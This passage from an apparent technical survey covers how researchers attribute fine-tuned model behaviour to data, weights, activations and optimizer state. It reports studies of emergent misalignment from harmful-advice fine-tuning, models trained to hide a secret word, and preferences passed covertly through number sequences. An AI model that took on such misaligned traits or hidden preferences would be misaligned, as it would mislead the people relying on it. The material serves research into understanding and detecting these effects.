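If SFT brings out something the base model already contains, attribution has to cover the pretraining data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried this for emergent misalignment in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many features. Fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules. The researchers took 23 features that made an aligned model misbehave when artificially strengthened, and looked for web documents that activated them.

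The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web pages from the corpus used for Olmo 3. The documents that activated the features most strongly often described villains, domination or coercion. For some features, the documents shared only a mocking tone. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the four models were trained on any of these pages, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

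The researchers then tested whether the documents could cause the behaviour. They used a language model to write a prompt for each document and clean up its text, then fine-tuned three of the models on the resulting pairs. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, from a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When the language model instead wrote new prompts and responses, using the same documents only as inspiration, fine-tuning on them made up to 10.42% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents led to 3.96% misaligned answers under the same settings, so the content of the selected documents mattered too.

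Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character formed in pretraining to the role of the assistant. If so, training on a story about a villain would not change the assistant until some training example had the assistant speak like a villain. The result could also have a simpler cause, since web text makes a poor answer to a prompt and fine-tuning on it damaged the models' coherence. Fine-tuning on human-written instructions and answers with the same content would help to distinguish these explanations.

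Attribution is easier to check when the pretraining corpus is public. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) scored documents from Olmo 3's public corpus for their influence on tests of social and scientific reasoning. Scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so the researchers pooled them into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 formats and 24 topics. The two kinds of reasoning depended on different parts of the corpus, with literature, for example, scoring highly for social reasoning.

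To check for causation, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn high-scoring material. Performance on the matching test fell more than it did after the model unlearned random documents from the same topic. They call this partial validation. Unlearning changes a finished model, and the result may differ from a model that never read the documents. The check also succeeded on two other models with public data, but the map of influential regions differed between them.

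### Tracing a component inside the model

Attribution can also explain why a part of the network developed. Chen and colleagues studied *induction heads*, components that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of B. The researchers replaced φ in the influence formula with a measure of how well one head does this, and used only the gradients for that head's weights.

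Tests of the scores used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights and the models' actual pretraining data from the period in which the heads emerge. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, delayed the heads' emergence, while repeating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code or even meaningless strings.

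These samples nevertheless changed the timing more than the outcome. Models trained with and without the extra samples eventually reached similar scores. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the period. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads arise from the training text as a whole, and that the influential samples only provide the signal in more concentrated form. Here too, attribution correctly identified samples with an unusually large effect, but the model could learn the same thing from the rest.

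## Which weights or activations carry the behaviour?

Training data can affect a finished model only through its weights, so if a fine-tuned model and its base respond differently to the same prompts, fine-tuning's changes to the weights must be the cause. Copying all the changed weights into the base would recreate the fine-tuned model, so researchers copy only some of them and measure how much of the behaviour the base then shows. The same technique works between two checkpoints of one training run, with or without the optimizer state, but most experiments here compare a fine-tuned model with its base.

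Almost all current language models are *transformers*. For each token in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer's *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. Its *feed-forward network*, made up of thousands of *neurons*, then processes each token separately. After the final layer, the stream at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

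### Copying activations from one model to another

In *cross-model activation patching*, researchers run a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same prompt. They replace the output of one component in the base model with the output of the same component in the fine-tuned model. The base model then finishes the calculation with its own weights. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to explain why training on arithmetic made a model better at an unrelated task.

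The task was to track which object is in which box. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as the apple in box F and the computer in box Q, and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be correct 14% of the time. Llama-7B answered 66% of the prompts correctly. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, answered 82% correctly, as did FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA.

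Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses for this task, and tested them by replacing each remaining head's output with its average. Llama-7B still scored 66%, while with random sets of 72 heads it scored almost nothing. With the same 72 heads, Goat scored 73% and FLoat 72%. Both scores are higher than that of the full Llama-7B, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had. Fine-tuning also increased the number of heads involved, since the equivalent sets in Goat and FLoat contained 175 each.

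The heads work in a chain. Some find the position of the right object in the prompt, others pass this position to the last token, and a final group, the *value fetchers*, uses it to look up the object. The researchers copied the outputs of one group at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, a recovery fraction of about 100% on a gap of 16 percentage points. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also produced a large gain.

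This transfer could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed the model's internal representations so much that the base model could no longer use them. But its success does not show that the value fetchers themselves improved. They come last in the chain, so their output includes the benefit of every earlier improvement. That output already represents the object they have looked up, so copying it is close to copying the answer. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the additional heads and better versions of the shared ones contributed.

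### Copying a result or the ability to compute it

An invented model with two components shows why activations and weights can give different answers. The first component multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. In the base model, a = 1 and b = 2, so an input of 1 gives an output of 2. Consider two ways in which fine-tuning could change this model:

- It raises a to 3 and leaves b at 2, so the output becomes 6.
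- It raises a to 3 and b to 4, so the output becomes 12.

These are the recovery fractions for each possible transplant into the base:

| Copied into the base | Only a changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|
| First component's output | 100% | 40% |
| Second component's output | 100% | 100% |
| First component's weight | 100% | 40% |
| Second component's weight | 0% | 20% |

When training has changed only a, copying the second component's output recovers the whole gap because that component passes on a stronger signal. Copying its weight recovers nothing because training did not change that weight. An activation transplant therefore shows where a signal passes, while a weight transplant tests whether the learned parameters can produce it.

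When both weights have changed, copying only one into the base model doesn't recover much. Copying the first gives 3 × 2 = 6 and copying the second, b, gives 1 × 4 = 4, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. The second does badly partly because it receives an input of 1 in the base model instead of the 3 it received in the fine-tuned model. This *upstream mismatch* can make a weight transplant fail even though the component learned something important. Restoring the old value of b in the fine-tuned model would lower its output from 12 to 6, a loss of 60% of the gap between the two models, but copying the new value into the base model recovers only 20%.

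### Changing the weights token by token

A transformer can use what it has learned at several points in a sentence. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Brad Pitt starred in a new film with a certain actress, and the prompt is "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The model might retrieve her name as soon as it processes "Brad Pitt" and carry it forward, or it might retrieve the name at the last token, just before answering. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls the first route *enrichment* and the second *recall*.

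If copying the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the base model makes the right name appear, it is hard to tell whether the copied layer retrieved the name or received it from an earlier layer. The stream at any layer contains everything that earlier layers have written, so the copy replaces all of the base model's earlier computation at that token with the fine-tuned model's.

Nief and colleagues therefore developed *dynamic weight grafting*, which changes the weights while the model is reading. For every component c and token position t, a switch determines which weights the model uses:

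weights of c at t = fine-tuned weights if the switch is on, base weights if it is off

The model processes the prompt one token at a time, and the computation for each token can use results from earlier ones. At each grafted position, the fine-tuned component takes the hybrid's current residual stream as input and adds its output to the stream without overwriting anything.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models on articles and questions about 1,000 invented films with real actors. They counted an answer as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Then they put the fine-tuned weights into the base model at different positions:

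| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| The first actor's name and the last token | full or nearly full accuracy in all four models |
| Only the last token | 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% after fine-tuning |
| Only the first actor's name | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everywhere except these two places | close to zero, like the base model |

The last row is also an ablation, because a base model with fine-tuned weights everywhere except in two places is identical to a fine-tuned model with its original weights restored in those two places. The learned weights in those places are therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour in the base model and, taken together, necessary for it in the fine-tuned model. Either place alone is sometimes sufficient, so a researcher who disabled only one could underestimate its importance.

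The two routes do not explain all of the results. With fine-tuned weights at every position except the last token, GPT-2 XL still did fairly well, while the other models scored close to zero. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, using fine-tuned weights at every position except the first actor's name worked much better than using them at the last token alone. Nief and colleagues suspect that tokens in between can also retrieve the fact, but did not pursue this.

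The prompt about Brad Pitt also leaves it unclear whether the last token matters because of its position or because of the word, since the last word, "with", is part of the relation between the two actors. The researchers repeated the test with a question whose answer began "An actor named", and the last token was again responsible.

The accuracy measure is lenient. In one example, Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the last token gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" less than 1%, but "Uta" ranked fifth, so this counted as a success. Both single routes look weaker under a stricter measure. Nief and colleagues chose the lenient one because their hybrids often favoured common words such as "the", or the title of a film where a name belonged. They suspect that mixing old and new features makes the model uncertain, so it falls back on frequent tokens. A hybrid's low score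 can therefore reflect this disruption as well as missing knowledge.

### Separating the fact from the task

Fine-tuning a model on facts about films also teaches it the form of the questions. A model trained only on sentences in which actor A comes before actor B usually fails to learn the relation in the other direction, which is called the *reversal curse*. Nief and colleagues used this to isolate the facts. They trained one model on both directions and another on only one, then moved weights from the first to the second. Both models had seen the same actors and kinds of sentence, so the main difference was whether they had learned the relation in the direction tested.

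In Gemma and Llama, grafting the feed-forward networks and the *output matrices* of attention in the last quarter of the layers, at the last token, recovered most of the fact. The output matrices convert what the attention heads have gathered into additions to the residual stream. Grafting the feed-forward networks without the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The rest of attention made little difference, presumably because the recipient had already learned which tokens to attend to in this kind of sentence.

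Earlier ablation work suggested a different division, in which disabling attention did more damage than disabling the feed-forward networks. Nief and colleagues think the results disagree because ablation deletes earlier computations and grafting does not. The recipient also matters, because disabling attention removes both the learned fact and the ability to read the sentence, while their recipient could still read it.

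Another experiment combined weights from three models. The base model received attention weights from a model that had learned the task with other actors, and output matrices and feed-forward networks from a model that had learned the facts being tested. The weights trained on those facts were active only at the last token. The best hybrids scored 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. This is good evidence, particularly for Gemma, that late layers can recall a fact about a name even when the model has not added that fact to its representation of the name.

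The synthetic sentences were very uniform, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, along with paraphrases. The name and the last token together again recovered nearly all of the performance, but each route alone recovered less than before. Each route alone also recovered less when the training on invented films was gentler, with a lower learning rate and unrelated text mixed in. Heavy training on repetitive examples may partly explain why one route was sometimes enough.

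### Copying single heads and neurons

Learning a fact and learning to follow instructions may change the weights in different ways. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instruction following using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The instructions were about the form of the answer, such as writing it all in capital letters or avoiding commas.

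A single next token says little about whether a model will follow such an instruction through a long answer, so Sun and colleagues measured an internal state instead:

1. They run the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction. The average difference between the activations at one layer gives a direction v, which represents that the instruction applies.
2. They copy the weights of one attention head or one neuron from the instruction-tuned model into the base.
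3. They run this hybrid on prompts with the instruction and measure how closely its activations at the chosen layer point along v.
4. They divide the increase in this similarity by the gap between the two original models.

The result is a recovery fraction for the internal state. Its usefulness depends on whether v represents the instruction. To check this, Sun and colleagues added v to the base model's activations, and the model then followed the instructions more often. They chose the layer where this worked best, usually past the middle of the network. Only six kinds of instruction gave a strong enough direction, so the results may not apply to instructions that a model represents in a more complicated way.

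Testing every neuron takes a long time. For the largest model, it took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A faster method estimates each score from the gradient, by multiplying the change in every copied weight by the effect that a small change would have:

estimated score = sum of (change in weight × gradient of similarity) / gap

This took 28 seconds. The estimate identified about 80% of the 1,000 neurons with the highest exact scores in the smallest model, but only 49% in the largest. It is useful for shortlisting neurons, but exact transplants still have to confirm the result.

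For the instruction to use capital letters, copying activations (activation patching) picked out mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights (weight patching) picked out mainly neurons in the early layers. Transplanting the early neurons restored much more of the behaviour than transplanting the heads, although the donor needed some of those heads. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons detect the instruction, heads in the middle layers collect and forward this information, and later neurons turn it into the right kind of text.

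They supported this account by tracing which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. In the smallest model, the overlap between these neurons and those selected by weight patching averaged 35%, and was 54% for the best-matching head. Part of this overlap may come from the method, because the tracing and the estimated scores multiply the same weight changes by related gradients. As more direct evidence, copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model at once restored a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions. Selections based on weight patching did better than those based on activations.

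The early neurons also act as a group. Removing a fairly small set made the behaviour collapse abruptly, though no single neuron was responsible for it. A test that moves one neuron at a time can miss these joint effects.

Transferring neurons between models could exaggerate the importance of early layers. An early neuron receives almost the same input in both models, so its new weights can work as they did in the donor. A later neuron may have adapted to signals that the base model does not produce. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because later neurons also restored much of the behaviour when the researchers judged them by the model's output instead of by v.

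The important neurons differed between tasks. When Sun and colleagues transplanted the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, the base model usually improved most on that instruction and less on the other five. So a developer who finds the neurons for one behaviour cannot assume that they also control a similar one.

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge versions of one base model that specialised in instructions, mathematics and code. They gave each version more weight in the components where it scored highly. Their merged models had the best average test results in three of four combinations. This suggests that the scores contain information about where abilities lie, though a good merge does not confirm that neurons and heads have the separate roles proposed for them.

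### When larger weights look like learned content

A weight transplant can also succeed for a reason largely unrelated to what the weights encode. Yu and Guth (2026) showed this in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* with a small image network. The network has six convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, and a final layer that uses them to assign a label.

Yu and Guth trained the network to memorise random labels for a set of small photographs, then a new set of random labels for the same photographs. The two sets of labels were unrelated, but learning the first sped up learning the second. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the data), each further epoch on the first set shortened training on the second by about one epoch.

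To find the source of this advantage, Yu and Guth kept one type of weight from the trained network and reset everything else to its initial value. They then trained the resulting network on the second task. Keeping only the final layer preserved a substantial part of the advantage, and so did keeping only the convolutional layers. This seemed to show that both had learned something useful.

However, the two types of layer had grown by very different amounts. The *norm* of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and it measures their overall size. During training on the first task, the norm of the final layer grew by a factor of 23.7, but that of the convolutional layers grew by only 14%. Yu and Guth therefore repeated the experiment after shrinking the weights they kept to their original norm. In each layer, they multiplied all the weights by one number, so the proportions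 between them stayed the same:

rescaled weights = trained weights × (original norm / trained norm)

The final layer no longer helped, while the convolutional layers helped almost as much as before. The final layer had helped only because its weights were large. With a fixed learning rate, larger weights can lead to larger gradient updates, so they sped up learning on the second task without storing anything useful from the first.

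This experiment measures the speed of later training, but the size of the weights can also distort a direct test of behaviour. Suppose a language model chooses between two answers whose scores, before conversion into probabilities, differ by 1. The model gives the preferred answer a probability of 73%. If a transplanted output layer is identical except that every weight is three times as large, the difference becomes 3 and the probability rises to 95%. The preference looks much stronger, although the new layer contains no new information about the answers. Repeating the transplant with the new layer rescaled to the norm of the layer it replaced would reveal this.

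The same concern applies to Sun and colleagues' estimated scores, which increase with the size of a weight's change. They compared their selected components with random ones, which controls for the number of components copied but not for how much fine-tuning changed them. A stricter comparison would use other components whose weights changed by similar amounts.

Yu and Guth also encountered upstream mismatch. They tested whether the advantage of the convolutional layers lay in their covariance, which describes the combinations of inputs a layer responds to most strongly. Preserving the covariance and resetting the rest changed each layer's outputs, so the next layer no longer received the inputs it had learned to use. They corrected for this by aligning each layer with the previous layer's new outputs. Part of the advantage remained after this correction, without which the transplant would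 have understated the role of covariance.

### When the expected carrier fails

Researchers often transplant the part of the activations they understand best, which may not be the part that carries the behaviour. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model was always right if the answer fell in the same year, but its accuracy dropped quickly for later dates and was 36.3% overall.

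Earlier work had identified how the model represents the numbers in these questions. It places each number v on several circles, and the position on a circle with period T is:

position = (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

On the circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 fall on the same point, so a number's position on this circle gives its last digit. Each circle lies in a *Fourier plane*, a two-dimensional part of the activations that researchers can read with simple probes.

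Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the model's accuracy to 71.9% and made the circles more regular. At the layer where the model computes the sum, the fit (R²) rose by an average of 0.23 for the periods the model uses, compared with about 0.04 for the others. These results suggested that the more regular circles caused the improvement in accuracy.

Todd and colleagues then trained another LoRA only to move the activations towards perfect circles. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, even though the loss did not depend on the model's answers. The approach also worked on a different task, predicting where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The activations for that task form a helix, and training on the helix alone reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

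Transplanting the circles into the base model produced little of the improvement on months, although these results make them look like its cause. For every prompt, the researchers replaced the base model's coordinates in the Fourier planes with those of a fine-tuned model and left the rest of its activations alone. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, which closed about 3% of the gap between the two models. Copying a random part of the activations with the same number of dimensions had just as little effect. Most of the improvement appeared when they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. The Fourier planes have 14 dimensions in total, so the difference in number is too small to explain such different results.

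Training the model to form better circles must therefore have changed something else that the base model needed. The successful training shows that the circles are a good training target, but after the failed transplant we know they are not enough to carry the behaviour at that layer. The planes represent the starting month and the offset. The transplant may have failed because the model had already started adding these together, so the cleaner versions came too late.

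The 16 directions are enough to transfer most of the gain, but there is no explanation of what they represent. They may contain much of the computed answer, as the outputs of the value fetchers in Llama-7B do. Finding directions that both transfer a behaviour and show how the model produces it is harder than finding directions that do only one of these.

### Activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

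Some differences between a fine-tuned model and its base are easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, six had trained on harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, and six had learned a game in which they hide a secret word. The last was a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

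The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the change that fine-tuning had made to the middle-layer activations.

They then converted this average difference into the words it corresponds to most strongly. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although neither the passages nor the model's training data were about cats. As baselines, the researchers applied the same procedure to each model's average activations without subtracting the other's, to show which words come from the text or the model in general rather than from fine-tuning.

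They also added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead. An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

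Adding the vector to a model that already has the behaviour shows what the vector represents, but not whether it could produce the behaviour in the base model. Testing that requires adding the vector to the base model, as Blank and colleagues did when they used the student's vector to give an untrained Qwen model an animal preference.

The study tested causation by ablating the difference from the fine-tuned model's activations. This made the model worse on its fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. If the ablation had only disrupted the model, performance should have fallen on both. The opposite effects suggest that fine-tuning had added a nearly constant shift to the activations, which helps on the training examples and hurts performance on other data.

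The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake whatever the prompt. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, and using examples on more than one subject also reduced them. In some cases, however, the model trained on the mixture learned the intended behaviour less well, so a weaker trace can partly reflect weaker learning.

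*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary, varied fine-tuning. This affects much of the research on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, which relies on narrow datasets. A single vector may carry a behaviour in these models because every training example pushed the activations in much the same direction. In an assistant trained on thousands of subjects, the same behaviour might depend on the prompt and on many components, and transplanting the average activation difference could fail. This objection applies less to Sun and colleagues' experiments, because their donor models had gone through general instruction tuning.

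## How does the moment of measurement change the answer?

Most of the weight transplant experiments described so far test the hybrid as soon as it is made. This is the right time if the hybrid won't be trained further, but if training continues, an immediate test can miss a cause completely, because an optimizer with momentum stores past gradients that will change the weights only at later updates.

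Suppose two training runs use momentum with a decay of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. At one moment, the *cut*, their weights are equal, but the velocity of one run is lower by 1. To keep the example simple, all later gradients are zero. Each update multiplies the velocity by 0.9 and then subtracts 0.1 times the new velocity from the weights.

| Updates after the cut | Difference in velocity | Difference in weights |
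|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.171 |
| 3 | −0.729 | 0.244 |
| many | close to 0 | close to 0.9 |

At the cut, the two models give identical answers to every prompt, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Later, their weights differ by nearly 0.9, and the optimizer contains almost no information about where the difference came from.

### Transplanting the optimizer state

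*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, a preprint that Qinyang Xu posted in August 2026, examines whether the same thing happens in subliminal learning. The experiments use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Leaving out some small corrections, each update is:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²

new weights = old weights − learning rate × m / √v

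The *first moment* m acts as the velocity. The *second moment* v makes the steps smaller for weights whose gradients are usually large. The weights w and these two moments make up the state of the training run, (w, m, v).

Xu gave two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B the same 40 updates with LoRA. For the next four updates, one copy trained on number sequences from a teacher with a preference, such as for owls, and the other trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. After these four updates, Xu copied w, m, v or any combination from the first run into the second, then trained every hybrid for four more updates on the same data, which excluded the biased teacher's numbers.

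The results are errors. For each hybrid, Xu compared its difference from the neutral run with the donor's difference from the neutral run:

error = sum of squared mismatches / sum of squared donor differences

An error of 0 means that the hybrid reproduces the donor exactly, and an error of 1 means that the transplant was no better than leaving the neutral run alone. Transplanting w and m together gave an error of about 0.005 for the physical state of the run. This combination came closer to the donor than any other incomplete combination in all 14 pairings of a random seed with a continuation.

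Those 14 results are about the inside of the model. Xu tested the final behaviour for three other preferences, with three seeds each, by measuring how much more probable the preferred word was than a reference answer on a fixed set of prompts:

| Copied from the donor | Cat | Red | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.325 | 0.309 | 0.256 |
| m | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.295 |
| w and v | 0.318 | 0.369 | 0.261 |
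| w and m | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Copying w and m also gave the lowest error of the four in each of the nine runs. Copying m alone had no effect on the weights, activations or outputs at the cut. Its effect appeared at the next update and then grew. In a repetition with Llama-3.2-1B, the effect on the weights was 0.061 after one update and 0.196 after four.

The decay rates help explain why v contributed so little. After 44 updates, the last four gradients make up about 35% of m but only about 9% of v. In addition, v affects the size of a step without setting its direction. This may not hold everywhere, since m and v together accounted for most of the effect in a single run of another small model, SmolLM2-135M.

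The transplants reproduced a very weak behaviour. The donor's preference for oak was 0.015 nats above the neutral run's, which raises the odds of "oak" against the reference answer by about 1.5%. The average effect was close to zero for cat and negative for red. The low errors therefore show that w and m carry whatever effects the teacher's data had on the model, including those that are not preferences.

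### What training carries forward, and what it becomes worth

A difference between two runs can persist without always having the same effect on behaviour. Xu separates the *carried difference*, which is the gap between the two states at the cut, from its *later value*, which is how much the final score would change for each unit of that gap. To calculate the later value, a researcher starts with the gradient of the final score and works backwards through every update after the cut. For small differences:

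final effect ≈ carried difference · later value

Suppose that the state has only two entries, and that the carried difference is 0.2 in one and −0.1 in the other. Three continuations of training could then have these results:

| Later value | Calculation | Final effect |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 2) | 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 × (−1) − 0.1 × 1 | −0.3 |

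The carried difference is the same in every row, so it is not enough on its own to predict whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker.

The exact version goes back to the updates on the teacher's data. Let d be the change that this data makes to the gradient at update t, and λ the effect on the final score of a small change in that gradient. Then:

final effect = ∫ Σₜ λₜ · dₜ dα

The sum covers all the updates, and the integral covers a gradual change α from neutral data to the biased teacher's data. The formula follows from the chain rule, so it holds for any disturbance of the gradients. In one rough comparison, Xu replaced the teacher's signal with random noise of the same strength and got fairly similar responses on three versions of the owl test. The comparison has no error estimates, but it suggests that these experiments explain how training preserves and uses a disturbance,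 and not why a disturbance from an owl-loving teacher favours owls.

To test the effect of later training, Xu trained Qwen for 80 updates, then for eight on owl or neutral numbers, and then for eight along one of three engineered continuations. Two of these combined, with opposite signs, the direction that most affects the owl score and the direction in which the gradients on owl and neutral numbers differ. The third was at right angles to both. Each owl run had a neutral run on the same continuation as its control, to cancel out the continuation's own effect. Averaged over seven seeds, the effects of the owl numbers were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 nats, so the same eight updates on owl numbers nearly halved the odds of "owl" on one continuation and nearly doubled them on another.

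Xu designed these continuations around the owl score, so they prove only that such a reversal is possible. When a random direction replaced the score-based one, the gaps between neighbouring continuations shrank from about 0.65 to about 0.14. Their sign was the opposite of that in the original experiment, but was the same in all seven seeds. A repetition in Llama-3.2-1B rules out the explanation that some continuations erase the difference. The difference in the model ended at almost the same size on all three continuations (1.513, 1.507 and 1.513), while its effects on behaviour were −0.131, −0.017 and +0.090.

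Ordinary training can also reverse the sign of the effect. For each of seven seeds, Xu continued training on six random schedules of the data. The owl numbers raised the final score in 29 of the 42 continuations and lowered it in 13. The product of carried difference and later value, computed over the whole continuation, predicted the sign correctly in all 42. Predictions from only the first one, two or four of the eight updates did worse than simple baselines in every seed.

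The evidence comes from one preprint, with models of at most 1.1 billion parameters. The continuations lasted 8 to 16 updates in the experiments on later value and only four in the Qwen transplants. A real fine-tuning run can have thousands. Direct transfer was weak in several models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect on animal preferences in the transplant experiments was −0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.013 between seeds. When an effect is this close to zero, it is less surprising that its sign depends on the order of a few batches. A strong behaviour might be harder to reverse.

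### If the optimizer restarts

When Zhang and colleagues left out a stage, they reset the velocity, as developers often do between stages. In the momentum example, resetting it at the cut would have kept the weights equal forever, while resetting it one update later would have left them 0.09 apart.

Xu's hybrid with the donor's w and v but the neutral run's m gives a rough estimate of how much a restart removes, though a real restart sets m to zero. The hybrid's preference for oak was 0.0092 nats, or 61% of the donor's. The missing 39% probably overstates the loss in practice, because the teacher's four updates came immediately before the cut, when m still held much of their contribution. At the end of a stage with thousands of updates, m mainly reflects the last few dozen gradients, and almost everything else the model learned in that stage is already in the weights.

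Optimizer state is therefore a serious candidate cause when a researcher changes the data mid-stage or resumes a run from a checkpoint, but a minor one across a restart. Even after a restart, the weights carry a difference from one stage into the next, and its effect on the finished model still depends on what the later stage does.

### Why an example's influence changes during training

Training examples can also have different effects at different times. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a small network that learns the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learns broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

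Early in training, examples of the dog improve the network's performance on the sparrow, because the two animals share many features, but hurt its performance on the pine. Once the network begins to separate mammals from birds, examples of the dog start to hurt its performance on the sparrow too. This harm is greatest just as the network learns the distinction.

Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining without the dog and comparing the losses on the other objects throughout training, and they found a similar pattern. They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, at different points in the run. For the cat, removing the dog did the most harm around epoch 3,000 and the most good around epoch 6,000. Two researchers who each tried only one of these windows would have reached opposite conclusions.

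The influence function in the earlier section on data attribution assumes a model at a minimum of its loss, which makes it unsuitable for a model halfway through training. Lee and colleagues instead sample many sets of weights near a checkpoint, favouring those with a low training loss, and record the losses on all the examples. They then calculate:

influence of z on φ = −covariance(loss on z, φ)

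Suppose φ is the loss on the sparrow. If this loss tends to be low when the loss on the dog is low, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so giving the dog more weight would lower the loss on the sparrow.

This formula shows why influence can peak during a transition. Suppose that the sampled weights fall into two groups, an old solution and a new one, with a share π in the new one. The covariance is:

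average covariance within the groups + π(1 − π) × (change in loss on z) × (change in φ)

In an invented case, the covariance within each group is 0.2, and moving from the old solution to the new one lowers the loss on z by 2 and raises φ by 1. When nearly all the samples are in one group, the covariance is about 0.2, so z is helpful. When the samples are evenly divided, the covariance is 0.2 − 0.25 × 2 × 1 = −0.3, so z is harmful. After the transition, z is helpful again. This argument relies on treating training as gradual Bayesian updating, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the connection to gradient descent is still a gap in the theory.

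The language model experiments used Pythia with 14 million parameters. They measured how tokens that continue a repeated pattern, the kind of text induction heads handle, influence one another. This influence began to strengthen around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon had the opposite effect.

These measurements track influence at successive checkpoints, so they don't establish that the timing of an example affects the model. A further experiment gives more direct support for that claim. Giving repeated patterns extra weight just as the induction heads began to form made the heads form much faster than giving the extra weight earlier. But an example can have a large effect at one moment and still have little effect on the finished model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, repeated samples made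 induction heads appear sooner without changing the final result much.

### Scores from the end of training and scores along the path

An influence function at the final checkpoint compares gradients from the finished model. By then, the gradient on an example may be close to zero because the model has learned it, even if that example changed the model a lot when it first appeared. Methods that follow the training path use the gradient from that earlier moment. For plain gradient descent, the score for an example z at step s is:

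score = η (gradient of final test loss)ᵀ (I − ηH) … (I − ηH) (gradient of the loss on z at step s)

Here η is the learning rate, and each later update contributes one factor (I − ηH), with its own learning rate and Hessian H. Reading the formula from right to left, we can follow the effect of z through the later updates to the test, much as Zhang and colleagues did for whole stages. A positive score means the final test loss would have been higher without z at that step.

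Many methods add up an example's scores over all the times it appeared. Lee and colleagues warn that this can hide opposite effects. If an example has a score of +3 early in training and −2 later, its total of +1 correctly estimates the result of removing it altogether, but a developer would do better to keep the early appearance and drop the later one. The warning needs some care because their measurements mostly concern an example's effect on the model at that point in training, while path scores estimate its effect on the finished model, and one can change sign without the other.

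Path scores also contain errors that grow with the length of the path. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such scores with actual retraining in which they left out one example at one update. They divide the errors into three kinds:

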